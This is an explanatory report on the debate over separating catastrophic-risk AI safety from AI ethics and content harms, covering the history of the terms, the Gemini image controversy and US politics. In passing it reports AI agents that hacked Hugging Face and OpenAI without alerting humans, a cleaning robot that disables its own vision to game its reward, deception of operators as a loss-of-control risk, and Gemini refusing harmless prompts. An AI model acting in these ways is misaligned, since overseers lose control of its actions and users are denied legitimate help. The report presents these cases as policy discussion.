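# The costs of separating catastrophic-risk AI safety from AI ethics and content harms

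## What is being separated, and the three forms separation takes

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm, but people disagree about which harms the phrase covers. Some use it to mean preventing catastrophe: mass killing with the help of AI, or AI systems that escape human control. Others use it to mean preventing any harm from AI, large or small, present or future. In the United States this disagreement has become political. Many conservatives regard work on bias and offensive content as partisan, and some people who worry about catastrophe want to keep their cause out of that dispute. Separation is the general term for setting work on catastrophic risk apart from the rest, which critics think does more harm than good.

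### Three kinds of harm

Catastrophic-risk safety is work to prevent AI from causing mass death or loss of human control, either because people misuse a system or because of the system's own conduct. The standard worry about misuse is help with biological or chemical weapons. As an example of the second risk, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting humans. The hack fell far short of a catastrophe, but it involved what people in this field worry about, which is capable systems acting together in ways that nobody had approved.

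AI ethics is work on harms that AI does to people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. A typical case is software that sorts job applications. If its training data record past prejudice, it may keep marking down the people employers marked down before. The same guide also gives the example of facial recognition, and lists the exploitation of workers and the environmental impact of data centres among the field's concerns.

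Content harms come from an AI system's output, such as hate speech, false claims, and sexual images of real people. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of an AI testing body, cites chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions and promoted radical views.

The boundaries between the three are loose. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, calls the difference between AI ethics and AI safety mostly one of emphasis. His paper *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) begins with Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Months earlier, Aaronson had thought the two names were more or less synonymous, but he then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström distinguishes only two camps and counts misinformation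 and deepfakes as matters for AI ethics. This report treats content harms separately because much of the political trouble arose over them.

### How "AI safety" came to cover all three

AI safety and AI ethics both took formal shape from the mid-2010s, largely separately. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the safety field drew on Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the possibility that AI with general abilities could end humanity. People concerned with ethics produced statements of principle and met at new conferences on fairness, accountability and transparency. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reported that for most of the preceding decade a small group used "AI safety" colloquially for "largely theoretical, catastrophic risks", while people who worked on algorithmic bias or surveillance saw themselves as working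 in entirely separate fields.

Even so, the term "AI safety" covered more than its users' main concern, and at least one insider thinks this was deliberate. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who later became a founding research director of the British institute, writes in his short history of the term, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, that people adopted it around 2015 to try to make research on human extinction respectable by including things like self-driving cars that do not crash. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defines its subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system.

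Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. If it is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase in its way, because its objective gives the vase no value. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. None of these examples involves extinction, because Amodei and colleagues thought extreme scenarios about superintelligence can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Their reason concerns method, while Krueger's explanation concerns reputation. The two are compatible, but Krueger presents his as a participant's interpretation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents the list of problems as the point at which the philosophers' worries became a technical agenda, from which later work on aligning, controlling and inspecting AI systems grew.

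Because "safety" covered both car crashes and human extinction, people began to speak of "short-term safety" and "long-term safety". Krueger objects that these terms lumped AI ethics together with the safety of self-driving cars, although the people involved hardly overlapped, and that they assumed the danger of extinction lay far off. Häggström supports the second objection with figures. He notes that as late as 2020 and 2021, estimates of the time left before AI became powerful enough to decide humanity's future tended to run to decades, and the most ambitious forecast of that period had its median three decades out. By 2024 many estimates had fallen to single digits of years. He proposed dropping the terms, since calling an event "long-term" when leading experts think it may come within the decade invites confusion.

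Critch and Krueger (2020) also tried to recover a precise name. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, they used "existential safety" for the prevention of human extinction and explained how it related to other concerns about AI. They wrote that AI systems then in use were too limited to threaten humanity's existence. Solutions to some of those systems' safety problems, such as the danger that autonomous vehicles pose to individual lives, could carry over to stronger AI, they argued, but a technique that failed to carry over could create a false sense of security. They treated fairness, accountability and transparency separately, as problems "not often considered AI safety problems" because many of them pose no direct physical risk, but which could become matters of existential safety once AI had effects on a global scale.

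Krueger says the new term spread to fight the dilution of the old one, but it did not replace the old one. When he joined the British institute, his fellow research director Yarin Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. Others had turned to "alignment", the problem of giving an AI system the goals that its makers intend, as the more specific name. According to Krueger, "AI safety" is now shorthand for preventing extinction again, although it also covers a larger set of concerns. A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff."

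*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, describes the same double meaning in written definitions. They use the name "Catastrophic Conception" for definitions on which the field exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harm from future systems. They point out that such definitions appear even in texts that start broadly. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, began with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then named existential risk as the field's particular concern.

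Governments settled on the broad meaning in the autumn of 2023. When Britain opened its AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised tests for "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. The founding paper named four areas for early evaluation:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with acquiring weapons
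- societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the security of the systems themselves, including how easily users can break their safeguards
- loss of control, which covers the ability to deceive human operators or to replicate without permission

The kinds of harm overlap even within this list. Large-scale disinformation campaigns appear alongside weapons among the dual-use dangers, while manipulation and persuasion appear among the societal impacts.

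The American institute was to cover a similar range of work. In the same week, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would establish a US AI Safety Institute, where researchers could evaluate "emerging AI risks" and address "known impacts". *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a note from the law firm Akin Gump to its clients, lists mitigating algorithmic discrimination, protecting privacy and authenticating AI-generated content alongside testing models for safety.

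Kamala Harris, then vice president, gave the reasoning in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November (Harris 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). A White House background note, preserved by the American Presidency Project (2023), described one aim of the speech as "Defining AI Safety" to include the full spectrum of risk, from potential catastrophe to bias, discrimination and misinformation. Harris spoke of elderly people who lose healthcare because of a faulty algorithm, and of women whose abusive partners threaten them with explicit fake photographs. She also asked whether a flood of AI-made falsehood was not "existential for democracy", applying a word associated with catastrophic risk to a content harm.

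Not everyone agrees that the meaning of "AI safety" widened in 2023. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had defined the problem first and had always defined it broadly. In her view, the British tried to narrow it to technical questions about future advanced systems. The broader work had indeed gone on for years under various names, but the technical literature used the phrase "AI safety" more narrowly. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed fairness and privacy as concerns distinct from their own, and in 2020 Critch and Krueger reported that people did not often count fairness as a safety problem. Nelson's description of Britain is also only partly right. The British institute did confine itself to the most advanced AI systems, but its founding paper included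 discrimination among the harms those systems might do.

### The Gemini images and "woke AI"

"Woke AI" is a label that American conservatives use for AI systems or policies they see as enforcing progressive views. The episode that did most to popularize the label began in early February 2024, when Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to make pictures of people. Users soon got historically absurd images, including Black founding fathers and, as Fortune (2024) reported, racially diverse Nazis. Google paused the feature on 22 February, after critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*).

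Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, published an explanation the next day in Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since a user anywhere in the world who asks for football players may not want players of a single ethnicity. He said the tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing. Both men were defending their own company, and critics blamed ideology rather than an engineering fault.

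The episode involved AI safety because companies and officials had by then extended the term to such decisions, though it had nothing to do with weapons or loss of control. In his article of 8 March, Albergotti observed that the choice of ethnicities in an image generator now counted as part of AI safety, and that Google had moved most of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. He also reported on a meeting that week of the committee that advises the White House on AI. One attendee feared that if the definition covered both content moderation and bioweapons, "AI safety" would become a synonym for what conservatives call woke AI.

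By July the association had reached the Senate. The Commerce Committee was considering a bill to write the US AI Safety Institute into law, and Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, called the body "a radical AI Safety Institute", as MeriTalk reported. He cited NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, not Gemini, because the guidance named misinformation, environmental impacts and the worsening of "historical, societal and systemic biases". The committee adopted one of his amendments, a provision against federal AI policies that promote critical race theory, which Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) calls the "no woke AI" amendment. It also approved the bill on a voice vote, and the sponsors included several Republicans, so the institute still had support in both parties despite the label.

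The Gemini pictures remained politically useful. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance cited the chatbot's Black George Washington in the same speech in which, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans*, he said that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about AI safety". That July, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its first example is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order attributes these changes to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy, whereas Raghavan had described a failure to foresee cases. The order does not deal with catastrophic risk.

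Krueger adds that racial and gender bias were major targets of the first safety and alignment work on language models, which made it easier for the Trump administration and technology interests to dismiss the whole subject as woke. He is unsure how well this tactic has worked.

### Renaming, narrowing and distancing

Separation takes three forms, each of which can happen without the others. Renaming changes the label of a field, body or programme. Narrowing removes bias, speech or other present harms from what a body or bill covers. Distancing means avoiding joint campaigns, or public association, with AI ethics and civil-rights groups. News coverage tends to treat the three as one, partly because the British and American governments both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025 amid arguments about what the institutes should cover.

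The British AI Safety Institute was previously the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that evaluated frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time). The institute's founding paper included discrimination among its concerns, so a change of name can go with a wide remit. Critch and Krueger coined a term that excluded fairness, but they did not distance themselves from AI ethics. In the same report, they described the overlap between existential safety and present-day ethics as a source of "fruitful collaborations".

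"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used the general term "AI safety" but covered only accidents, while expressing strong support for work on privacy, fairness and policy. This only resembles narrowing, because choosing a topic for a paper takes nothing away from anyone. Cruz's successful amendment is a closer case. It restricted what federal AI policies could contain but left the name "AI Safety Institute" in the bill.

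Distancing is the hardest of the three forms to document, because a group can do it by declining invitations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, as summarised in *Studying People to Study AI*, sort the ways ethics and safety researchers deal with one another into radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. A researcher can disengage without changing job title or mandate, and without a press release.

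Advocates of separation hope to gain political protection. They argue that officials will have less reason to attack work on catastrophic risk or cut its funding if they no longer associate it with disputes over race and speech. The protection would need to be durable, meaning it lasts through changes of government and officials and a rise in public attention.

Opponents of separation raise four objections. The first is that it loses allies, including the civil-rights and ethics groups that also want AI companies held to account. The second is that a body that drops a word or a subject after politicians attack it appears to capitulate, whatever its reasons. The third is that researchers who study bias and researchers who study catastrophe often use the same tools, so separating them may split work that belongs together. The fourth is that people whom AI already harms, such as a rejected job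 applicant or a woman in a fake photograph, still have their problems after an institute drops those problems from its remit.

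## The case for keeping catastrophic risk apart from bias and content harms

People who favour separation give two kinds of reason, which support different forms of it. Some argue that bias and extinction are such different problems that they need different names and different experts. Others argue that conservatives dislike work on bias and will turn against anything they associate with it. Unlike the first argument, the second depends on who holds power and what they dislike.

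### Different names and different experts

In March 2024 Yudkowsky told Albergotti that he wanted one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for the project of getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans, arguing that people usually do better when they think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risks from AI, asked for more precision in general. He thought someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes, and someone worried about open-source models should talk about those. He guessed that the word "safety" had almost reached its widest use.

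Bias and catastrophic risk differ in ways that affect how people work on them. An unfair loan model leaves a record, so an auditor can compare the applicants it rejected with those it accepted, and the bank can then correct the model and compensate people. There is no record of AI systems taking control from humans, and if that happened, people might be unable to correct the mistake afterwards. Researchers who study loss of control therefore rely heavily on tests and on arguments about systems that do not exist yet.

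Albergotti applied the point to institutions. He asked readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration also had to prevent discrimination at work, retrain laid-off employees, check that every product was safe and cut carbon emissions. He thought the US AI Safety Institute was heading that way, with a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. He also thought that no agency or profession could attend to every effect of AI. Albergotti regards today's AI as automation and does not share Yudkowsky's fears, so a person can accept his argument without expecting a catastrophe.

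Yudkowsky and Aguirre's argument supports renaming. Albergotti's comparison also supports narrowing, but only if someone else takes up the discrimination work that an AI body drops, a condition he does not mention. OSHA can leave discrimination alone because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission deals with it. None of this is a reason for distancing. Cancer charities and heart charities have different names and specialists, and they still campaign together against smoking.

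Yudkowsky also said that most people who work on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were trying to broaden every term for anti-extinction work in order to kill that work. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, said the terms were being confused on purpose, to the benefit of people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If they were right, people worried about extinction would have good reason to distance themselves from people trying to destroy their cause. But neither man offered evidence of intent, and Alondra Nelson denied that anyone had broadened the term. According to Krueger's history, safety researchers had broadened it themselves.

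### Guilt by association

The political argument is that busy people may judge one issue by what they have heard about another with the same label. A senator who knows little about AI may first hear the phrase "AI safety" in a story about a chatbot that drew Black founding fathers. When a bill to test whether models can help make bioweapons is also described as "AI safety", the senator already has an opinion of it. The attendee who worried about "woke AI" had this in mind, and Albergotti agreed that lumping the issues together exposes all of them to "toxic political discourse".

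Cruz's attack on the US AI Safety Institute followed this pattern, though at that point the association had led only to an insult and an amendment.

*Preventing AI Safety Politicization* is a post on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophe. Its author calls AI ethics "left-coded" and regards association with it as one of the most plausible ways for AI safety to become partisan soon. The post borrows a model from the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, in which a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups can manage an issue for years in technical terms, changing policy in small steps. Then a crisis, a new moral story in the media or a social movement pushes the issue into open partisan conflict, where policy can change suddenly. The author's worst case is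 that one party comes to oppose AI safety measures altogether.

The author advises AI safety people not to join the same movement as AI ethics, but also not to appear to oppose it or compete with it for attention. This advice rules out both joint campaigns and public quarrels, so Yudkowsky's remarks about people who work on AI bias would go against it.

However, the post's main example fits its argument badly. In the author's account, American gun control became a partisan issue after a 1977 convention at which the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. On this account, the issue became partisan because an opposing organisation changed its purpose, not because supporters of gun control chose the wrong allies.

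### A second cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI catastrophe, gives a more general reason for AI safety advocates to stick to one cause. The essayist imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress, founds an institute to deflect it, and also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her opinions on zoning may be correct, but people will wonder how serious the threat can be if she has time for other issues, and they will begin to see the asteroid as one more political cause.

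The essayist does not want AI safety to stay out of politics, which would be impossible for people who want governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties with rivals. The essay distinguishes "load-bearing politics", which the goal of preventing catastrophe requires, from "hobby politics", which covers everything else. Each opinion on a hobby subject costs the speaker some credibility with people who disagree, and the whole movement shares the loss. The essay ends with three rules:

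- Safety organisations make no endorsements, except perhaps over AI safety itself, and take no institutional position on any other subject.
- The more public a person's role in AI safety, the more that person keeps other causes private.
- The movement deliberately cultivates champions on both the left and the right, because a universal message will not be enough.

The essay's examples of hobby politics include the Middle East, immigration, feminism and housing in San Francisco, but none concerns AI. Applying the rules to bias is a further step. A commenter defending the essay came close to taking it by contrasting a technology that might kill everyone with "nasty deepfakes" and other mundane harms, which society must deal with but which will not end the world.

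The step is plausible, because work against biased hiring software would not by itself keep humanity alive. But the asteroid example works because zoning has nothing to do with asteroids. An astronomer who also warned about small meteorites that damage houses would not puzzle anyone, so the damage to credibility that the essayist describes should be smaller for bias than for housing. Whether politics is load-bearing or a hobby also depends on what works. An alliance with people who campaign against deepfakes would be load-bearing if it helped to pass a law on dangerous models.

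Some commenters rejected the advice altogether. One argued that the community's distance from the left had already done harm. According to this commenter, the left had decided years ago that people should not use AI or help build it, and that governments should restrict it as far as possible. Safety researchers who lacked the left's suspicion of business joined commercial AI companies to work on alignment, and those companies ended up racing one another. The commenter thought that if these researchers had belonged to the left, they would have been warier of the profit motive and opposed AI from outside the companies. The commenter called the failure to ally with the left one of the community's biggest missed chances.

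The defender replied that the left mostly thinks AI is a scam, so an alliance would tie AI safety to people who reject its central premise. The critic named two left-wing writers, Mike Monteiro and Sam Kriss, who had written about AI destroying life on Earth. Another commenter said these were rhetorical flourishes in complaints about cultural decline. The defender granted that Bernie Sanders and other prominent people on the left do speak about existential risk, but thought most of the left had a different focus. The participants offered only examples, and the claim that researchers would have stayed out of the companies is a guess.

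A later comment on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* disputed the boundary between the causes. Its writer expects AI to kill everyone, most probably by first making a few people so powerful that they become dictators. The writer therefore sees wariness of concentrated power as part of preventing extinction, and thinks the safety movement should move to the left to acquire it. Another commenter doubted that people would react as the asteroid example assumes. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, posts about everything from foreign politics to terminology, yet his readers can still tell that he considers climate change an existential threat.

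### Persuading the party in power

The essay's defender favored courting Republicans because they would hold the presidency until at least 2028. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, had acted on the same reasoning in 2024. Its post *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes months of meetings with Republican lawmakers, congressional staff and think-tank researchers. Fewer than 2% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists in the company's survey had identified as conservative, so few people in the field could make the case from inside the party.

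AE Studio presented preventing human extinction to Republicans as conservative in the most basic sense, since it preserves civilisation and its values. It also linked alignment to competition with China, arguing that an AI system outside human control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese system would. The company reported that lawmakers became alarmed once they understood how little developers know about the inner workings of their models, and that examples of poor security at AI companies and Chinese theft of intellectual property added urgency. Some lawmakers then proposed more money for the US AI Safety Institute. AE Studio blamed the political difficulty on both the left, for conflating existential risk with bias, and the right, for being prone to dismiss all safety concerns as "woke AI".

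These are AE Studio's own reports of private conversations. The company does the kind of research it recommended funding, and admitted that this had made it reluctant to lobby for it. The request was also easy to grant, since AE Studio asked for research funding and light regulation, and said that a conservative approach did not require slowing AI down. Republican interest in such a programme is weak evidence that Republicans would accept limits on companies. The pitch was also not the only thing that changed minds. By February 2025, Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, also for AE Studio, attributed Washington's new seriousness about advanced AI largely to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the announcement of Stargate, a large American data-centre project.

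Some conservatives later asked for much more. In May 2026, a coalition led by the conservative group Humans First wrote to Trump asking for mandatory safety tests before companies release frontier models, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The signatories included Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, dozens of pastors and regional activists, and a staff member from Aguirre's Future of Life Institute. The letter compared the tests to controls on nuclear material and the certification of aircraft.

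The letter is good evidence that catastrophic risk can win allies on the right. But it gives little reason to think the cause must be narrow to do so, because it listed election integrity and targeted disinformation among its concerns, alongside bioweapons and cyberattacks. In October Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that combined stronger AI safeguards with visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The "Second Cause" essayist had listed immigration as hobby politics, but for these conservatives it seems to have been part of the reason to join. That is closer to the essayist's remark that each side needs a native reason to care.

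Supporters of regulation also need votes in Congress. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reported in September 2026 that Brad Carson, co-founder of Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation with backing from the AI company Anthropic, thought a bill might need compromises on two points to win both parties. One was how easily the government could shut down a faulty model. The other was whether the bill should cover only existential risks, such as help with biological weapons, or also matters such as liability and children's use of chatbots. This argument for narrowing a bill doesn't depend on senators' objections to "woke AI".

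Republicans were divided that month. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* reported that at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where both men spoke, the Texas Republican Chip Roy said free-enterprise friends in his party had "scolded" him for raising questions about AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, preferred to let AI companies police themselves. Trump, whose view matters most if those in power decide, called the risks a "hoax", rejecting catastrophic risk itself, whether or not it was linked to bias.

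### What happened to climate change

"Second Cause" uses climate change to show why a universal message fails. Climate change affects everyone, and campaigners could appeal to concern for polar bears and everybody's children, yet American opinion divided by party. The essay gives several reasons. Carbon taxes and drilling restrictions threatened industries that spent billions to portray the subject as left-wing. The remedies resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international coordination. Activists then joined other left-wing causes, and sceptical Republicans concluded that climate action was part of a left-wing agenda they disliked.

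Only the last of these reasons concerns discipline. If money and the nature of the remedies were enough to divide the parties, careful activists could at most have delayed the split. The essayist partly accepts this, and describes agreement between the parties as unstable and something opponents will try to upset. The rules are meant to avoid giving those opponents easy grounds for attack, but the essay offers no evidence of how much that would have helped.

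*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) found that climate scepticism, including among Republicans, tracked the messages of party leaders, especially Democrats. Republicans seemed to be reacting against the people who were telling them about climate change. The Breakthrough Institute notes that many activists, scholars and journalists instead blame the growth of climate denial on decades of effort by conservatives and their industry allies, usually citing the brothers Charles and David Koch. Merkley and Stecula measured scepticism with nearly 200 opinion polls, in a quarterly series from 2001 to 2014 and an annual one from 1986, and used software to analyse news coverage. The polls alone could not show causation. An experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks also supported their reading, though such volunteers do not represent the country.

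*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) gives an example of such a message from the Senate. A Democratic senator told his colleagues that they could believe every major American scientific society or "the Senator with the snowball". He was probably right about the science, but Republicans who heard him also learned to associate the subject with Democrats.

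Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found a similar reaction to policies. Most Republicans in their 2014 and 2016 national surveys believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats did. But both ordinary citizens and politicians supported proposals from their own party and judged proposals from the other less favorably. Their evidence included an experiment and interviews with four former members of Congress.

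These findings give little support to the rule about pet causes. The messages in Merkley and Stecula's study were about climate change, so silence on housing or immigration would not have removed them. The findings give much more support to the essayist's rule about champions on both sides, because a cause with well-known Republican advocates is harder to identify with Democrats. *Politics is an EA blindspot* goes further and recommends having partisan advocates, operatives and funders on each side, as successful corporate lobbies do, rather than trying to look neutral. Such a network would need some people whom Republicans trust and others whom Democrats trust, but nobody in it would have to avoid civil-rights groups.

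Ozone depletion is the usual example of an environmental problem that stayed out of party politics. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* lists framing as one reason, along with clear, immediate evidence and industry's help in crafting the solution. Industry opposed climate policy, and some of the AI industry has opposed regulation too. According to the Hindustan Times, California and New York would have passed bolder laws on reporting AI safety incidents if not for opponents such as Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Its supporters include Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI. The laws concerned incident reports and penalties, so they met opposition even though bias and offensive images were not at issue.

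*Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026), published in *The American Conservative*, said that the White House and its supporters had settled on beating China as their main argument and were trying out effective altruism as the enemy within. Effective altruism is much closer to catastrophic-risk safety than to AI ethics. *The Current AI Strategic Landscape* had compared the fight over AI to the one over climate, with the public and experts on one side and corporations and government on the other, and called polarisation almost inevitable.

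Voters had not yet fully divided by party. In April 2025, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, and party made no significant difference after accounting for traits such as age, income and ideology (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). The gap was still small in May 2026, when 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Fox News, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

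By the autumn there were signs of a partisan split. In October the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% by August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The change of president in between may explain some of this shift.

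Separationists can use one result from the October poll. Most people in both parties thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, while Democrats cared more than Republicans about environmental harm. But the parties also agreed about protecting workers, which concerns a present harm. If AI becomes as polarised as climate change, this agreement may not last long. Zhou (2016), who studied Republicans' responses to messages about climate change, warned that on a highly polarised issue, a message people disagree with can push them further away.

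## The case for a broad conception of safety, and for alliance without merger

Opponents of separation disagree about the alternative. Some hold a broad conception of safety, which covers any harm from AI, and want a single field. Others want alliance without merger, in which AI ethics and catastrophic-risk safety remain two fields with their own names and priorities but cooperate on particular laws and research problems. This arrangement is compatible with renaming but not with distancing.

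### Nelson and Lazar

Alondra Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar made the case for the broad conception in a July 2023 article in *Science*. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrow technical approach and called for more work on "sociotechnical" safety, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a hiring model might pass every laboratory test and still do harm because managers treat its scores as final. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, quote the article's claim that unchecked digital technologies serve power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. Nelson and Lazar concluded, "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too."

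When Albergotti asked Nelson about the term in March 2024, she said Harris's London speech had committed the United States to the broad meaning, which covered issues such as young people's mental health, consumer fraud against older people, and the algorithmic surveillance of workers. She said all of these had "some bipartisan support". If she was right, a broad field need not be partisan.

Her examples help her case, however, because they include none of the subjects that Ted Cruz objected to four months later (misinformation, environmental impacts and bias). In the October 2026 poll, the parties also divided over the environment but not over workers. A body could therefore cover some present harms, such as fraud and worker surveillance, without inviting Cruz's attack.

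Nelson also thought the broad meaning had come first. Wang (2024) gives her some support in *Contesting AI Safety*, writing that her Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights drew on conventional safety science and included discrimination and bias under its principle on safe systems. But Fearnley and Habli write that engineers in this tradition mainly try to prevent harm to human health, property and the environment, and treat injustice as secondary if they consider it at all. They argue that, by this standard, people have stretched "safety" to cover both systemic injustice and existential risk. Their argument is stronger for the loss of human agency than for mass death, which is a harm to human health.

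Fearnley and Habli do not say whether broadening the meaning of "safety" was good overall. One benefit they see is that developers who must argue that their system is safe now have to specify which harms they mean. One cost is quarrels among researchers. John Tasioulas, an Oxford ethicist, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit in Britain had expanded safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". He directs an institute for AI ethics, so critics of the broad meaning are not only people worried about extinction.

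### The argument for one field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini avoid relying on history. In *What Is AI Safety?* they ask which meaning it would be best to have, a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception.
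2. A good concept of AI safety should explain why the projects that everyone already counts as AI safety belong together. It should also help to reduce harm from AI.
3. The Safety Conception explains the field better than a definition confined to future catastrophe. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it is indifferent to the kind of harm at stake. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason that it produces instructions for making bombs, namely the text on which its developers trained it.
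4. To see which concept reduces more harm, compare two research communities. In the Safe Scenario, people rank projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and politicians consult whoever knows how to prevent harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, people rank projects by how much future catastrophe they can be expected to prevent, and politicians consult only experts on that.
5. The Catastrophic Scenario gives low priority to some useful projects automatically. It also shuts out people who know about present harms, and their knowledge might have helped with catastrophe too.
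6. A narrow meaning lets companies talk about safety while they resist effective regulation, a practice known as "safety-washing".
7. The field should therefore adopt the Safety Conception.

They make the same comparison with a third community, the Engineering Scenario, which uses only engineering methods. They reject it because it would exclude theoretical work on whether advanced AI systems would have reasons to seek power. Separationists should welcome that conclusion, since such work is central to their cause.

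Step 5 refers to people who study bias, privacy, misinformation and similar subjects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a catastrophe-only field would turn away some of them for bad reasons. Two teams might run nearly identical experiments on a current model, but only the team that presented its results as lessons about future systems would count as doing safety research. That team would probably consist of people who already accepted the narrow definition. A Stanford Ethics in Society report on a workshop that Lazar helped to organise identifies community advocacy organisations as another absent group, but leaves open what role they should have.

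Harding and Kirk-Giannini make demanding practical recommendations. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, AI companies not to have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders of AI safety to accept proposals that do not mention catastrophe. They say their objections apply to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. The objections therefore cover Yudkowsky's request for two names if he also wants two fields.

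### What a separationist would deny

Much of the argument depends on step 4, which assumes that people in the broad field rank projects by merit. Funders also respond to news stories, career concerns and personal sympathy. Victims of present harms can testify to a committee, but a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims. A separationist can therefore argue that work on catastrophe would lose an open competition even if it deserved to win, and that a separate field protects it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer only the simpler worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophe, replying that the field would give catastrophe priority whenever that work had more merit.

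They also suspect that it would not have more merit, but they offer no estimate. Anyone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone will disagree. Such a person could accept their definition of AI safety and still want to spend nearly all the field's money on preventing catastrophe, so agreeing on the definition would not settle the field's priorities.

The scenarios also leave out politics, apart from politicians who seek advice. Neither includes a legislature that cuts the whole field's budget because it dislikes part of the work, which is what separationists fear. A broad field that used its money better might still prevent less harm if it had much less of it.

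A separationist could also question step 3. Lessons from current models matter for catastrophe only if they carry over to more capable ones, and Critch and Krueger worried in 2020 that they might not. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that the plausibility of this premise varies from case to case, but they think it has no bearing on the quality of an experiment on present systems. Someone whose only aim is to prevent extinction, however, needs to know whether the premise holds before paying for the experiment.

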